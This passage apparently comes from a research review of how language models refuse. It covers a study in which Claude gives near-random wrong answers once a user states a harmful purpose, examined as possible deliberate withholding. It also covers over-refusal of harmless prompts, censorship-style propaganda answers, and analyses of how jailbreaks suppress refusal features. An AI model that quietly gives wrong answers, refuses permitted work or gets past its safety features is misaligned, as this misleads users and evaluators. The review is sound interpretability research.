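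That leaves about nine questions in which the feature favoured the wrong option, but the model answered 67 incorrectly. In at least 58 of those, the feature still favoured the right option. This is good evidence that the information is usually still present, provided that the feature tracks correctness as well under harm pressure as it does in ordinary questions.

The answer selection heads gave the two options similar attention, often with slightly more on the wrong one, and copied the wrong letter forward. If they had worked normally and a later component, such as the last MLP layer, had reversed their output, they would still have attended more to the right option. The mistake was therefore already present in the heads' output, so a late reversal can't be the main cause, although later layers might add to the effect.

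### How a refusal feature disturbs the heads

The remaining explanation was that refusal features interfere with the heads themselves. QK attribution showed that the usual interaction, which raises the score of tokens with the "correct answer" feature, still occurs under harm pressure. But a second interaction also appears, which lowers the scores of some tokens. Its main query-side feature is labeled "refuse and redirect" and is active, in a broad collection of text, where an assistant notices harm in a request and offers an alternative.

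"Refuse and redirect" interacts with harm-detection features, which are active on harmful phrases. In a typical answer selection head, their interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs, so it lowers attention unusually strongly. "Refuse and redirect" has a negligible interaction with the "correct answer" feature, so it does little to lower an answer's score just because the answer is marked as correct.

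The heads therefore direct attention away from content that looks harmful, whether or not it is correct. In these questions, the correct answer is presumably often the more harmful one, because it would help the user carry out the plan.

A toy version shows how this can produce near-random answers. Suppose a head attends only to the two options, and each option's score is a "correct answer" term minus a harm term:

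| Condition | Score of right option | Score of wrong option | Attention to right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful purpose | 4 − 0 = 4 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 95% |
| Harmful purpose stated | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 45% |
| "Refuse and redirect" removed | 3 − 0 = 3 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 88% |
| Harm detection removed at the right option | 3 − 0 = 3 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 91% |
| Harm detection strengthened at the wrong option | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 73% |

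In the second row, the "correct answer" term still favours the right option by 3 to 1, as the feature did in the real model. The harm term outweighs this advantage, so the wrong option comes out slightly ahead.

### Testing the mechanism

If the toy version is right, removing "refuse and redirect" should restore the right answer. Suppressing this feature in Claude raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93% (about 120 of the 129 questions). Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, and the heads' attention moved back towards the right options.

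The narrower test is the strongest evidence in the study because changing only the queries affects only where the chosen heads attend, whereas suppressing a refusal feature everywhere might make the model more willing to answer for many reasons. Its result is also easier to trust than those of many experiments that disable refusal, because damage to the model is very unlikely to raise accuracy from chance to 93%.

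About nine questions remained wrong, the same number for which the "correct answer" feature favoured the wrong option in the earlier test. If these were the same nine questions, the two findings together would account for nearly every error. Comparing the tests question by question would show whether they were.

The test of harm detection was less successful. In the toy version, removing the harm signal from the right option works about as well as removing "refuse and redirect". In Claude, suppressing the harm-detection feature at the right option did not consistently restore the answer. But strengthening it at the wrong option, so that it too registered as harmful, raised accuracy to 81%. This required intervening at earlier layers, and at more of them.

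This asymmetry suggests that several features detect harm and that the researchers suppressed only one of them. The others would remain after that suppression, while an artificially strong signal at the wrong option could still change the outcome. The researchers consider this explanation and also report that error terms interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they do not yet understand, so some of the harm signal may lie outside the dictionary. There is strong evidence that "refuse and redirect" disturbs the heads, but what it reacts to is only partly explained.

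Later work by some of the same researchers shows that features that seem to represent the same concept can have different effects. In Anthropic's May 2026 update, two features that both appeared to represent the colour green were active on the same word in a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mostly fed features for numerical colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about green's code. A feature convincingly labelled as detecting harm could likewise have little effect in some contexts, so researchers need to check what each candidate feeds.

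### Is the model withholding the answer on purpose?

The researchers found that Claude represents the right answer, but a reaction to harmful content disturbs the attention heads that would normally retrieve it. This mechanism is simpler than the strategy they were investigating, in which Claude works out the right answer and then reasons about how to keep it from the user. The mechanism doesn't require Claude to choose an answer because that answer is wrong.

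The near-chance accuracy fits this account. The behaviour is a poor safeguard, because a user who asks the same question without mentioning a harmful purpose gets the right answer. It could also mislead evaluators, since a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge. The study covers only one simple kind of question in one model, so it can't rule out more strategic withholding elsewhere, especially in models that reason at length before they answer.

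A drop in attention to harmful words can weaken or strengthen safety, depending on what the attention head does with the information. Some jailbreaks draw the attention of refusal-supporting heads away from the harmful request, which makes refusal less likely. Under harm pressure, however, heads that retrieve answers stop attending to harmful content, and the model becomes less likely to help.

### Medical symptoms and fraud

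Since the answer selection head that Luger and colleagues examined also works on ordinary text, "refuse and redirect" might affect more than multiple-choice answers. The harm-pressure study contains some evidence of this. The researchers found another key-side feature that interacts negatively with "refuse and redirect" in the answer selection heads, one for users listing medical symptoms. When a user describes symptoms and asks for a diagnosis, Claude typically declines and recommends a doctor. By default, the model doesn't attend to the symptom words, at least partly because of similar feature interactions.

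The same pattern appeared in a request for help with fraud, where a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. In both cases the model replaces the requested help with something safer, which fits the feature's label well. But these cases are only a starting point, because they lack the accuracy measurements and steering tests that support the multiple-choice result. A useful next test would be to suppress "refuse and redirect" and see whether the heads then attend to the symptoms and the model's advice changes.

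Anthropic asks readers to treat the study like "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting. Outside researchers can't repeat the main experiments, because neither the model's weights nor the dictionary of features is public. Luger and colleagues have released an online demo for some of the model's heads, but it shows only stored results for a few examples and can't run new interventions. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, so newer Claude models may handle such questions differently.

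The base model, before post-training, answered all 129 questions correctly even when a harmful purpose preceded them. Harm pressure therefore appears only after post-training, but this result does not show whether post-training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

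## Refusal features in open models and their link to heads

Outside Anthropic, researchers mostly study refusal features in open models, and they usually start from the refusal direction. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* (2024) describes an early attempt to rebuild this direction in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini from two SAE features. Erasing the rebuilt direction weakened refusal at least as much as erasing the original, but the researchers doubted the result was robust, partly because they had tested only 100 requests. Two features can also summarise the direction without explaining what in a request leads the model to produce it.

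### Working back from the refusal direction

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for early features that could change the refusal direction later in the network. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small chat model, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They ran the model on a prompt and measured $p$, the projection of the layer-15 residual stream onto the refusal direction at the last token.
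2. They calculated the gradient of $p$ with respect to the layer-5 stream $x_t$ at every prompt token $t$.
3. They took the dot product of each gradient with each feature's decoder direction $d_i$ and added up the results.
4. They added the highest-scoring features to the prompt, one at a time, to see whether the model would refuse.

The score in the third step is:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_t d_i \cdot \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_t}$$

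The three prompts were questions about how to hug a person, test a new bacterium in a laboratory and get a client to pay for a service. Gemma normally answers all three. On the hugging prompt, the top feature concerned sexual content, and adding it made the model refuse to write explicit material. The features with the most negative scores on that prompt concerned greetings and farewells, which make a hug seem harmless. On the payment prompt, adding a feature for scams made the model refuse to help with fraud.

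This is consistent with findings in Claude, where features for particular dangers feed into a more general refusal signal. The wording of the refusals is weaker evidence than the change in the projection, because the reason a model gives can result from the refusal, as it did in Claude.

A gradient measures how much a feature would change the projection per unit of activation, which may differ from how much the feature contributed on a given prompt. Suppose a "sexual content" feature would raise the projection by 2 per unit but is inactive on the prompt, while a "strategy" feature raises it by only 0.5 per unit but has an activation of 6. The first contributes nothing and the second contributes 3, but Lee, Breck and Arditi's method would rank the first higher. The method is suited to finding features that would make the model refuse, but it doesn't identify the features behind an actual refusal.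 The study also covers only three handwritten prompts and one arbitrarily chosen early layer.

### Separating harm features from refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for features that contribute to real refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each harmful request, they first shortlisted the features in every layer whose decoder directions are closest to the refusal direction. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each feature pushes the model towards "I", the usual first word of a refusal, rather than the first word it writes when the refusal direction is removed. They kept the 20 features with the largest estimated effects.

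To test the 20 features, the researchers reversed their activations, which is stronger than removing them, and used a judge model to check for harmful replies. They used 300 requests from three standard sets. The two-step method worked well in both models. Similarity to the direction alone was enough in Llama but not in Gemma, and attribution patching without the shortlist did poorly because it often picked features that only distinguish the two words. The researchers chose the features on the same requests they tested, so the result shows that each request has a small influential set but doesn't show that one set works for all requests.

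They next compared seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the sets for every category. Changing these common features disrupted refusal more than changing the features specific to one category, even on requests from that category. Yeo and colleagues therefore call the common features refusal features and the rest harm features.

Reversing the harm features weakened the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, measured at the chat tokens after the request, as expected if harm features drive refusal features. Altering random sets of features 100 times as large weakened them by only 5% and 19%. However, the researchers had selected the harm features partly for their similarity to the refusal direction. Reversing them therefore pushes activations directly against that direction, which could weaken the refusal features even if the model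 never used the harm features to detect anything. Random features don't control for this, so a better comparison would be features equally close to the refusal direction but unrelated to harm.

The same two groups also help to explain jailbreaks. Yeo and colleagues took harmful requests in disguised wording and had another model rewrite them plainly. The table shows how much weaker the features were on the disguised version, for cases where the model refused the plain one:

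| | Gemma, attack succeeded | Gemma, attack failed | Llama, attack succeeded | Llama, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal features | 73% | 18% | 40% | 10% |
| Harm features | 49% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, successful attacks mainly weakened the refusal features and left the harm features nearly intact, which is consistent with other evidence that a model can detect harm without refusing. In Gemma, they weakened both sets of features considerably.

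Yeo and colleagues also trained two classifiers on plainly worded prompts, one using the refusal features and the other using the whole residual stream. They tested both on disguised harmful requests that Llama had not refused, and so counted "harmless" as the correct answer. The refusal-feature classifier was right 66% of the time and the residual-stream classifier only 3%. The residual-stream classifier had therefore labelled 97% of these requests harmful, which is what a safety monitor should do. The refusal features were better at predicting whether Llama would refuse, but worse at detecting the attack.

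### Silent features that still matter

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, use the same two models and 861 harmful requests. They first collect the features closest to the refusal direction, adding more until removing them all stops the model from refusing. They then test small random blocks of these features and keep a block only if it clearly affects the probability of "I". Finally, they repeat this pruning with different random choices and keep only the features that survive every time.

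For the third stage, they train a factorization machine, a classifier that gives weight to pairs of features as well as to single ones. If $x_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, its prediction is:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, x_i x_j$$

Each feature has a weight $w_i$ and a short vector $v_i$. If two features have vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0) and activations 3 and 1, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 to the prediction, but nothing if either feature is inactive. The researchers look for new features whose vectors resemble the vectors of features they already have.

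| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct features after pruning | 2,538 | 110 |
| Attack success when removed | 33% | 70% |
| Distinct features after the third stage | 2,702 | 556 |
| Attack success when removed | 31% | 57% |

The feature counts are totals over all requests. Without any removal, the models apparently gave harmful answers to 4 and 71 of the 861 requests. Removing the same number of random active features produced harmful answers to five requests in Gemma and none in Llama, so the pruned sets matter.

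The third stage is less convincing. The factorization machine learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so its feature pairs help with classification but may not cause refusal. Features from an ordinary linear classifier worked on only 101 requests in Llama, which Prakash and colleagues take as evidence that refusal features interact nonlinearly. But the factorization machine had an advantage, because the researchers used it to find features similar to ones they already knew were important.

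77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features were inactive on the requests where they supposedly mattered. Yet when the researchers removed only the active features, the number of successful attacks fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Their explanation is that removing some features activates others that do the same job. They call these "hydra" features.

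Backup features make it hard to find a whole circuit by removal. Suppose a model refuses when its total refusal signal is at least 3. A main feature normally supplies 5, and two backups supply 2 each, but only when the main feature is missing:

| Features removed | Main | Backup 1 | Backup 2 | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Refuses |
| Main | removed | 2 | 2 | 4 | Refuses |
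| Both backups | 5 | removed | removed | 5 | Refuses |
| Main and backup 1 | removed | removed | 2 | 2 | Complies |
| Main and backup 2 | removed | 2 | removed | 2 | Complies |

Removing any single feature changes nothing, so testing one feature at a time would make all of them look unimportant. A search for the smallest set whose removal stops refusal would find two features and leave out the third, although all three can take part. Which backup it leaves out depends only on the search order.

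In Llama, however, the evidence for backups of this kind is weaker. After the researchers removed the active features, 74% of the redundant ones became active on system tokens, nearly always on the marker that opens the text. This marker comes before the request and can't carry any information about it, so features active there can't be detecting harm. Yeo and colleagues exclude the marker for this reason, and because activations there are abnormally large. The newly active features may push towards refusal whatever the user asks, or they may be a side effect of disturbing a token that later heads can read. The case for real backups is stronger in Gemma, where the redundant features became active on a wider range of tokens, with only 16% of their activity on the first token.

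### Features that others hold down

A feature can also be silent because other features suppress it. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, suggest that a jailbreak may succeed this way. For example, framing a request as fiction might activate story features that hold down a safety feature. The study uses transcoders for five small and medium-sized models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The suppression acting on feature $f$ is:

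$$\gamma_f = \sum_s |w_{s \to f}|\, a_s$$

The sum covers each active feature $s$ with a negative connection $w_{s \to f}$ to $f$, and $a_s$ is the average activation of $s$. If one feature has an average activation of 4 and a connection of −0.5, and another has an average activation of 3 and a connection of −1, the suppression is 2 + 3 = 5.

Swain and Dutta selected 50 candidate safety features per model and removed each one separately. For 78% to 100% of the candidates, depending on the model, this turned a statistically significant share of refusals into compliance. The largest share for a single feature was 82.5%, counting only prompts on which that feature was active. When an automated attack reworded the requests, suppression of the highest-scoring features increased two- to fourfold, and their activation fell by up to 80%. The best evidence that this suppression causes compliance is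 that strengthening the suppressing features without changing the prompt also made the model comply more often with related harmful requests, while strengthening random features did not.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), a separate study of Llama-3.1-8B, also found that jailbreaks weakened all of its top 25 features. Only six of them were active on any of the jailbreak training examples. Still, suppression may not account for the whole effect. Swain and Dutta count only direct connections between features through the residual stream. A safety feature's activation would also fall if attention heads stopped carrying a signal from the harmful words, as happens under some attacks, and their measure would not capture this.

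### A shared core and an opening word

Refusals over missing information or ability have different directions from safety refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examines 11 categories of refusal to see whether they share features. For each category, it ranks SAE features by how much more often they are active when the model correctly refuses than when it correctly answers. A feature active on 80% of the refused prompts and 10% of the answered ones scores 0.7.

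A small core of features recurred across the categories, while many others were specific to one or a few. Some of the specific features accompanied curt replies such as "I don't understand", and others accompanied legal disclaimers. Adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. Some of the similarity between the directions' effects is unavoidable, because the models refused nearly everything at the strengths used in the main results.

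The differences are clearer when directions are removed. Erasing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety categories. Erasing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories had a much broader effect, stopping 87% of refusals in Qwen-7B, 70% in Llama-3-8B and 81% in Gemma-2-9B. The categories therefore share an important component but also have parts of their own. Joad and colleagues looked only at the token just before the reply, so the shared component probably consists more of features for the decision to decline than of features that detect a problem earlier in the prompt.

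Even features that accompany nearly every refusal may not cause it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied how Qwen3-1.7B declines factual questions it can't answer, which may work differently from safety refusal. The refusal direction contained several style features, including hedging, politeness, official language and apology. The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, but strengthening it never made the model begin with an apology. The model's refusals usually begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", and strengthening a feature for the word "As" changed the predicted first word to a refusal opening on all 30 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly.

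However, only about a third of the resulting replies were refusals. The others began like a refusal and then gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing any feature, produced refusals at about the same rate. The feature therefore seems to control only the opening of the reply. This matters because Yeo and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues both selected features by their effect on the word "I". Both groups then checked full replies, so their sets are less likely to contain only features for the first word.

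### What amplifying refusal costs

If refusal features were cleanly separate from the rest of the model, strengthening them should make it safer without other effects. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in Phi-3 Mini. They listed the features that were active on at least two tokens of a single refusal, fewer than 100 in all, and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals on 250 other prompts. The table compares two strengths of amplification with a system prompt that asked the model to consider safety:

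| | No change | Moderate | Strong | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Success of multi-turn attacks | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| General knowledge score | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| Mathematics score | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Amplification made the model much safer on direct requests but greatly lowered its benchmark scores. The model didn't refuse any of the benchmark questions, so over-refusal can't explain the drop. Amplifying a philosophy feature instead could lower the scores even more, so the damage seems to come from holding a feature at a high value throughout the text, not from a special conflict between safety and ability. A test on Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar trade-off.

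A different way of choosing features might reduce the side effects. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method from OpenAI that combines a feature's possible influence with how active it was. For direction $d_i$ at token $t$, the attribution is:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

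Here $a_t$ is the model's activation, $\bar{a}$ is the average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on a particular reply. A positive attribution means the feature made that reply more likely. The method averages the attribution over the prompt's tokens and subtracts the same average for a reply without the behaviour.

Suppose a feature's projection is 4 above average. If $g_t \cdot d_i$ is −0.5 for a refusal and 0.3 for an answer to the same prompt, the attributions are 2.0 and −1.2. The difference is 3.2 in favour of refusal.

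The OpenAI researchers tested the method on two other behaviours, broad misalignment and inappropriate agreement with a user's beliefs. For both, more of the method's top 100 features could change the behaviour than of the top 100 chosen by differences in activation. For refusal, the method could take a borderline request that the model sometimes refuses and compare the refusals with the compliant replies. The request's topic and danger would cancel out, and the method would use whole replies instead of one opening word. But it wouldn't work on requests that the model always refuses, and a better-chosen feature might still cause damage when held at a high value.

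Sparse features also need a fair comparison with simpler interventions. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) counted a reply as harmful only if it was also coherent. In Gemma-2-9B, removing features at one layer looked more efficient than steering with a refusal direction across all layers, but less efficient than steering with the direction at that same layer. For adding refusal, the direction also preserved general ability better than the features did. Luo and colleagues found no single feature that worked as a switch, whereas Swain and Dutta report large effects for some single features. The two studies use different kinds of dictionary, and Swain and Dutta counted only prompts on which the feature was active, so the results don't directly conflict.

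### The missing link to attention heads

Most of these studies use residual-stream SAEs. A feature in the residual stream could come from one head, many heads or an MLP, and its dictionary direction doesn't show which. Yeo and colleagues left attention and MLP features to future work. Prakash and colleagues also used residual-stream SAEs, although the set they chose for Llama includes attention outputs.

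Lists of heads, by contrast, don't show what information each head used. The probe scores that Yin, Leong and colleagues gave to heads, for example, measure only how strongly each head pushes towards refusal. Siu and colleagues found that attention layers make the largest single contributions to the refusal direction in every model they studied, so a feature circuit without heads leaves out some of the main sources of the signal.

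Yeo and colleagues report that harm features are active on words such as "bomb", and that refusal features peak at the chat tokens after the request. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any influence from the harmful word on those later tokens must pass through at least one head. Some harm features are also active on the chat tokens themselves, where they could affect refusal features without a head. Reversing the harm features only on the harmful words would isolate the influence that passes through heads.

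Two existing methods could then identify the heads. Head loadings give each head's share of the connection between a harm feature and a refusal feature, and direct feature attribution traces an attention feature to particular heads and source tokens. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a similar calculation for transcoders that measures how much one token contributes to a feature through one head. The attribution graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* already include the heads' OV circuits in each connection, so researchers would only have to split each connection's total by head.

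This could show that heads with identical refusal scores do different jobs. Suppose three heads each write 2.0 along the refusal direction at the last token:

| Head | From harm features on the harmful word | From refusal features at earlier tokens | From features present in every chat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

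Head 1 carries the evidence of harm, head 2 passes on a decision made earlier, and head 3 would write almost the same amount if the user asked for a cake recipe. A ranking by projection would treat all three as equally important.

No published study appears to have combined attention heads and features to explain refusal in an open model. The closest work on refusal covers one or the other. *CRaFT* (2026) uses circuits of cross-layer transcoder features to select refusal features, while Chu and colleagues showed that detection heads influence refusal heads but did not identify the features involved. The harm-pressure study combined heads and features, but it studied Claude and concerned wrong answers rather than ordinary refusals.

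The public SAEs for Gemma chat models make such a study possible, although reconstruction errors, frozen attention patterns and backup heads would complicate it. The connection from harm to refusal may also involve several steps, some in MLP layers, so heads may be responsible for only part of it. A convincing test would take the heads with the largest loadings, replace their outputs with those from a matched harmless prompt, and measure both the refusal features and the full reply.

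## What safety training changes inside the model

To learn which parts of a chat model's refusal circuit existed before safety training, researchers can compare the model with the base model it came from. The two share an architecture, so weights from one fit into the other. Researchers can build a hybrid from both to test which of the weights changed by safety training are necessary for refusal.

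### Swapping weights between models

Zhou and colleagues replaced only the attention weights in an aligned chat model with those of the base model. The hybrid was almost as safe as the chat model, although disabling a single safety head in the chat model made it much less safe. They conclude that attention's contribution to safety comes mainly from pretraining.

The researchers also compared the ten highest-scoring heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, both built on the Llama-2-7B base model. The two lists overlapped considerably, whether the researchers flattened the heads' attention or shrank their outputs. This is consistent with the heads already doing something relevant to safety in the base model. But the scores came from Ships, which counts any change as a safety effect, so the shared heads may be ones whose removal disturbs any model built on Llama-2. Ranking the heads again on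 harmless prompts would help distinguish these explanations. The weight swap is better evidence because it measures how the model behaves.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, worked in the opposite direction. They took a model that answered harmful requests and gave it weights from a safety-trained version of the same model. One pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, whose safety training used about 15,000 examples. The other was Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-tuned version of it. They kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the original answered. The table shows how many of 30 such prompts each hybrid refused:

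| Safety-trained model | Weights transplanted | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | Attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| | MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| | MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |

The MLP weights always transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. In a larger test with the RealSafe pair, the hybrid with trained MLP weights refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts, and the hybrid with trained attention weights refused 8.

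The two studies built almost the same hybrid, combining trained MLP layers with untrained attention and differing only in smaller parts such as the token embeddings. Both results suggest that most of the change needed for refusal is in the MLP layers, but one hybrid was almost as safe as the chat model, while the other refused only 61% of the prompts. The choice of prompts could explain part of this gap. Zong and colleagues left out every request that the original model already refused, so their test contains only cases where safety training made the difference.

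The researchers chose these 100 prompts because the safety-trained model refuses all of them, so the other 39 refusals must also depend on the trained attention weights or on one of the smaller parts that the transplant left out. Safety training changes attention in ways that matter, but mostly in combination with the MLP layers. The comparison doesn't show that a typical MLP weight matters more than a typical attention weight, because the MLP layers hold several times as many weights as attention in both architectures.

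The same MLP weights also caused over-refusal. On 100 harmless prompts chosen in a similar way, the hybrid with trained MLP weights refused 33 and the hybrid with trained attention weights refused 2. In this model, useful and mistaken refusals seem to depend on much the same weights.

To find which MLP layers matter most, Zong and colleagues divided them into blocks of four and added one block at a time, always choosing the one that produced the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, one for each combination of model pair and prompt set. In the Llama pair, though, this ranking rests on little evidence, because that block alone produced only two refusals on one prompt set and one on another. On the third set, no block produced any refusals, so the researchers broke the tie by counting other safe answers.

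Adding trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals. On TwinPrompt, with six of RealSafe's seven blocks, the model refused 24 harmful prompts and 9 harmless ones; with all seven, it refused 19 and 11. The blocks evidently depend on one another, so assigning each a fixed share of the model's refusal behaviour makes little sense.

### Why an unchanged head can still be essential

Measurements of finished models seem to give attention a larger role. Siu and colleagues calculated how much each attention or MLP layer contributes to the refusal direction $r$. If $r_c$ is the difference between component $c$'s average output on harmful prompts and its average output on harmless ones, its share is:

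$$\alpha_c = \frac{r_c \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

In the toy model with refusal direction (3, 4), suppose an attention layer contributes a difference of (2, 1) and an MLP layer contributes (1, 3). The attention layer's share is 10/25, or 40%, and the MLP layer's share is 15/25, or 60%.

They found that attention layers made large contributions and MLPs made smaller ones spread over more layers, and that in Qwen3-4B the MLPs in layers 12 and 14 contributed against refusal. Frank estimates that MLP layers in Qwen3-8B supply only about 23% of the direct contribution to refusal words, though the share is higher when all the prompts concern one topic.

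Individual attention layers can have the largest shares even if attention layers together don't supply most of the total. Siu and colleagues found that 28% to 48% of components were sufficient for steering. Across their four models, these components included 32 MLP layers and only 13 attention layers.

The weight swaps show whether safety training changed a component's weights in a way that matters for refusal, while the contribution measurements show what the component writes in the finished model. A head can write a signal that refusal depends on even if safety training never changed that head.

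Suppose a head copies a harm signal to the last token of the prompt, an MLP layer multiplies the signal, and the model refuses if the result is at least 3. Safety training strengthens the head slightly and the MLP layer a great deal:

| Model | Signal from the head | MLP multiplier | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Complies |
| Chat model | 5 | 1 | 5 | Refuses |
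| Chat model with base attention | 4 | 1 | 4 | Refuses |
| Base model with trained attention | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | Complies |
| Chat model with the head removed | 0 | 1 | 0 | Complies |

This simple model reproduces the main results. Restoring the base attention weights, or transplanting the trained ones into the base model, has little effect on refusal, but removing the head stops it. The head would also contribute a large share of the refusal direction, because its output differs so much between harmful and harmless prompts.

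It can also explain the 39 missing refusals. A less obvious request might produce a signal of 2.8 with base attention and 3.5 with trained attention. The chat model would refuse that request, but the hybrid with base attention would answer it.

The explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test. If it is correct, a safety head should write nearly the same signal in the base model as in the chat model. Evidence that base models refuse about half of harmful requests fits this prediction but does not isolate the role of individual heads. The strongest evidence that Llama-2 needs a particular head comes from flattening that head's attention, which may damage the model more generally. The measurements also come from different models.

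A head could write a new signal after safety training because training changed the head itself, or because it changed the MLP layers below, which alter the head's input. Running the base model's version of the head on the chat model's residual stream would help tell these apart. If its output matched that of the chat model's head, the new signal would come from the changed input.

### Does training change detection or response?

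The toy model assumes that the base model already detects harm and that safety training mainly changes the response. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, looked for a similar separation between detection and response in political censorship by comparing models that had learned to handle the same topics differently. The study tested whether each model's activations distinguish sensitive questions from matched controls, then examined how the models answered sensitive questions in Chinese.

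For the first part, Frank used a linear probe on 48 prompts. With so few prompts and thousands of activation values for each, the probe can fit even randomly shuffled labels perfectly. Frank therefore trained it on five topics, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tested it on a sixth. Shuffled labels then gave about 50% accuracy. The table sets the real accuracy beside people's classification of the replies, which could fall into more than one category:

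| Model | Probe accuracy on new topics | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

All four models contain enough information to identify the sensitive questions, but they answer them very differently. GLM-4 usually gives the facts, while Qwen2.5 almost always repeats the Chinese government's account, so detecting the topic isn't enough to determine the answer.

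The results are weaker evidence that the models detect political sensitivity itself. The sensitive questions are about Chinese politics and their controls are about other subjects, so a probe could succeed just by recognising Chinese politics. The accuracies in the table also come from whichever layer worked best. Averaged over the middle and later layers, accuracy was about 79% for GLM-4 and 83% for Phi-4-mini, so the models are less equal at detection than they appear in the table.

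The comparison also doesn't show that post-training caused the different responses. The models come from different companies and were pretrained on different data. A model pretrained on more official Chinese sources might repeat their account without any post-training to do so. Comparing each chat model with its own base model would separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused three of 16 in Chinese, so its response depends partly on the language of the question. A lack of information can't easily explain the refusals, because the model had enough to discuss these topics.

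Frank also removed the direction that separates sensitive questions from controls. In GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini together, accurate replies rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. This change is too small to show that the direction controls censorship in these models. In Qwen3-8B, the same kind of intervention often made the model substitute a different event for the one it was asked about, such as Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. Removing the direction apparently damaged the model's knowledge of the topic as well as its response.

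A test that counts only refusals can miss a change in policy. Within the Qwen family, the refusal rate on the Chinese questions was 6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 25% for Qwen3-8B and 0% for two Qwen3.5 models, but the Qwen3.5 models' answers scored 5 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda). The scores come from a single judge model, so small differences mean little, but the newest models clearly hadn't become neutral. Studying a refusal circuit wouldn't reveal this kind of control, because the model has learned to answer in a particular way instead of declining.

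Comparing a model before and after post-training gives better evidence about harmful requests. Under harm pressure, the post-trained Claude 3.5 Haiku often gave wrong answers, while its base model was unaffected. But base models also refuse some harmful requests, so pretraining must supply part of the response as well as the ability to detect harm. Post-training seems to strengthen and redirect responses the model could already produce.

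### Three training methods, three circuits

If safety training mainly changes the response, the training method might affect how the model produces it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation.

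The supervised methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the researchers built a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. The comparison between supervised training with and without reasoning is therefore better controlled than either comparison with ORPO, where both the method and the data changed.

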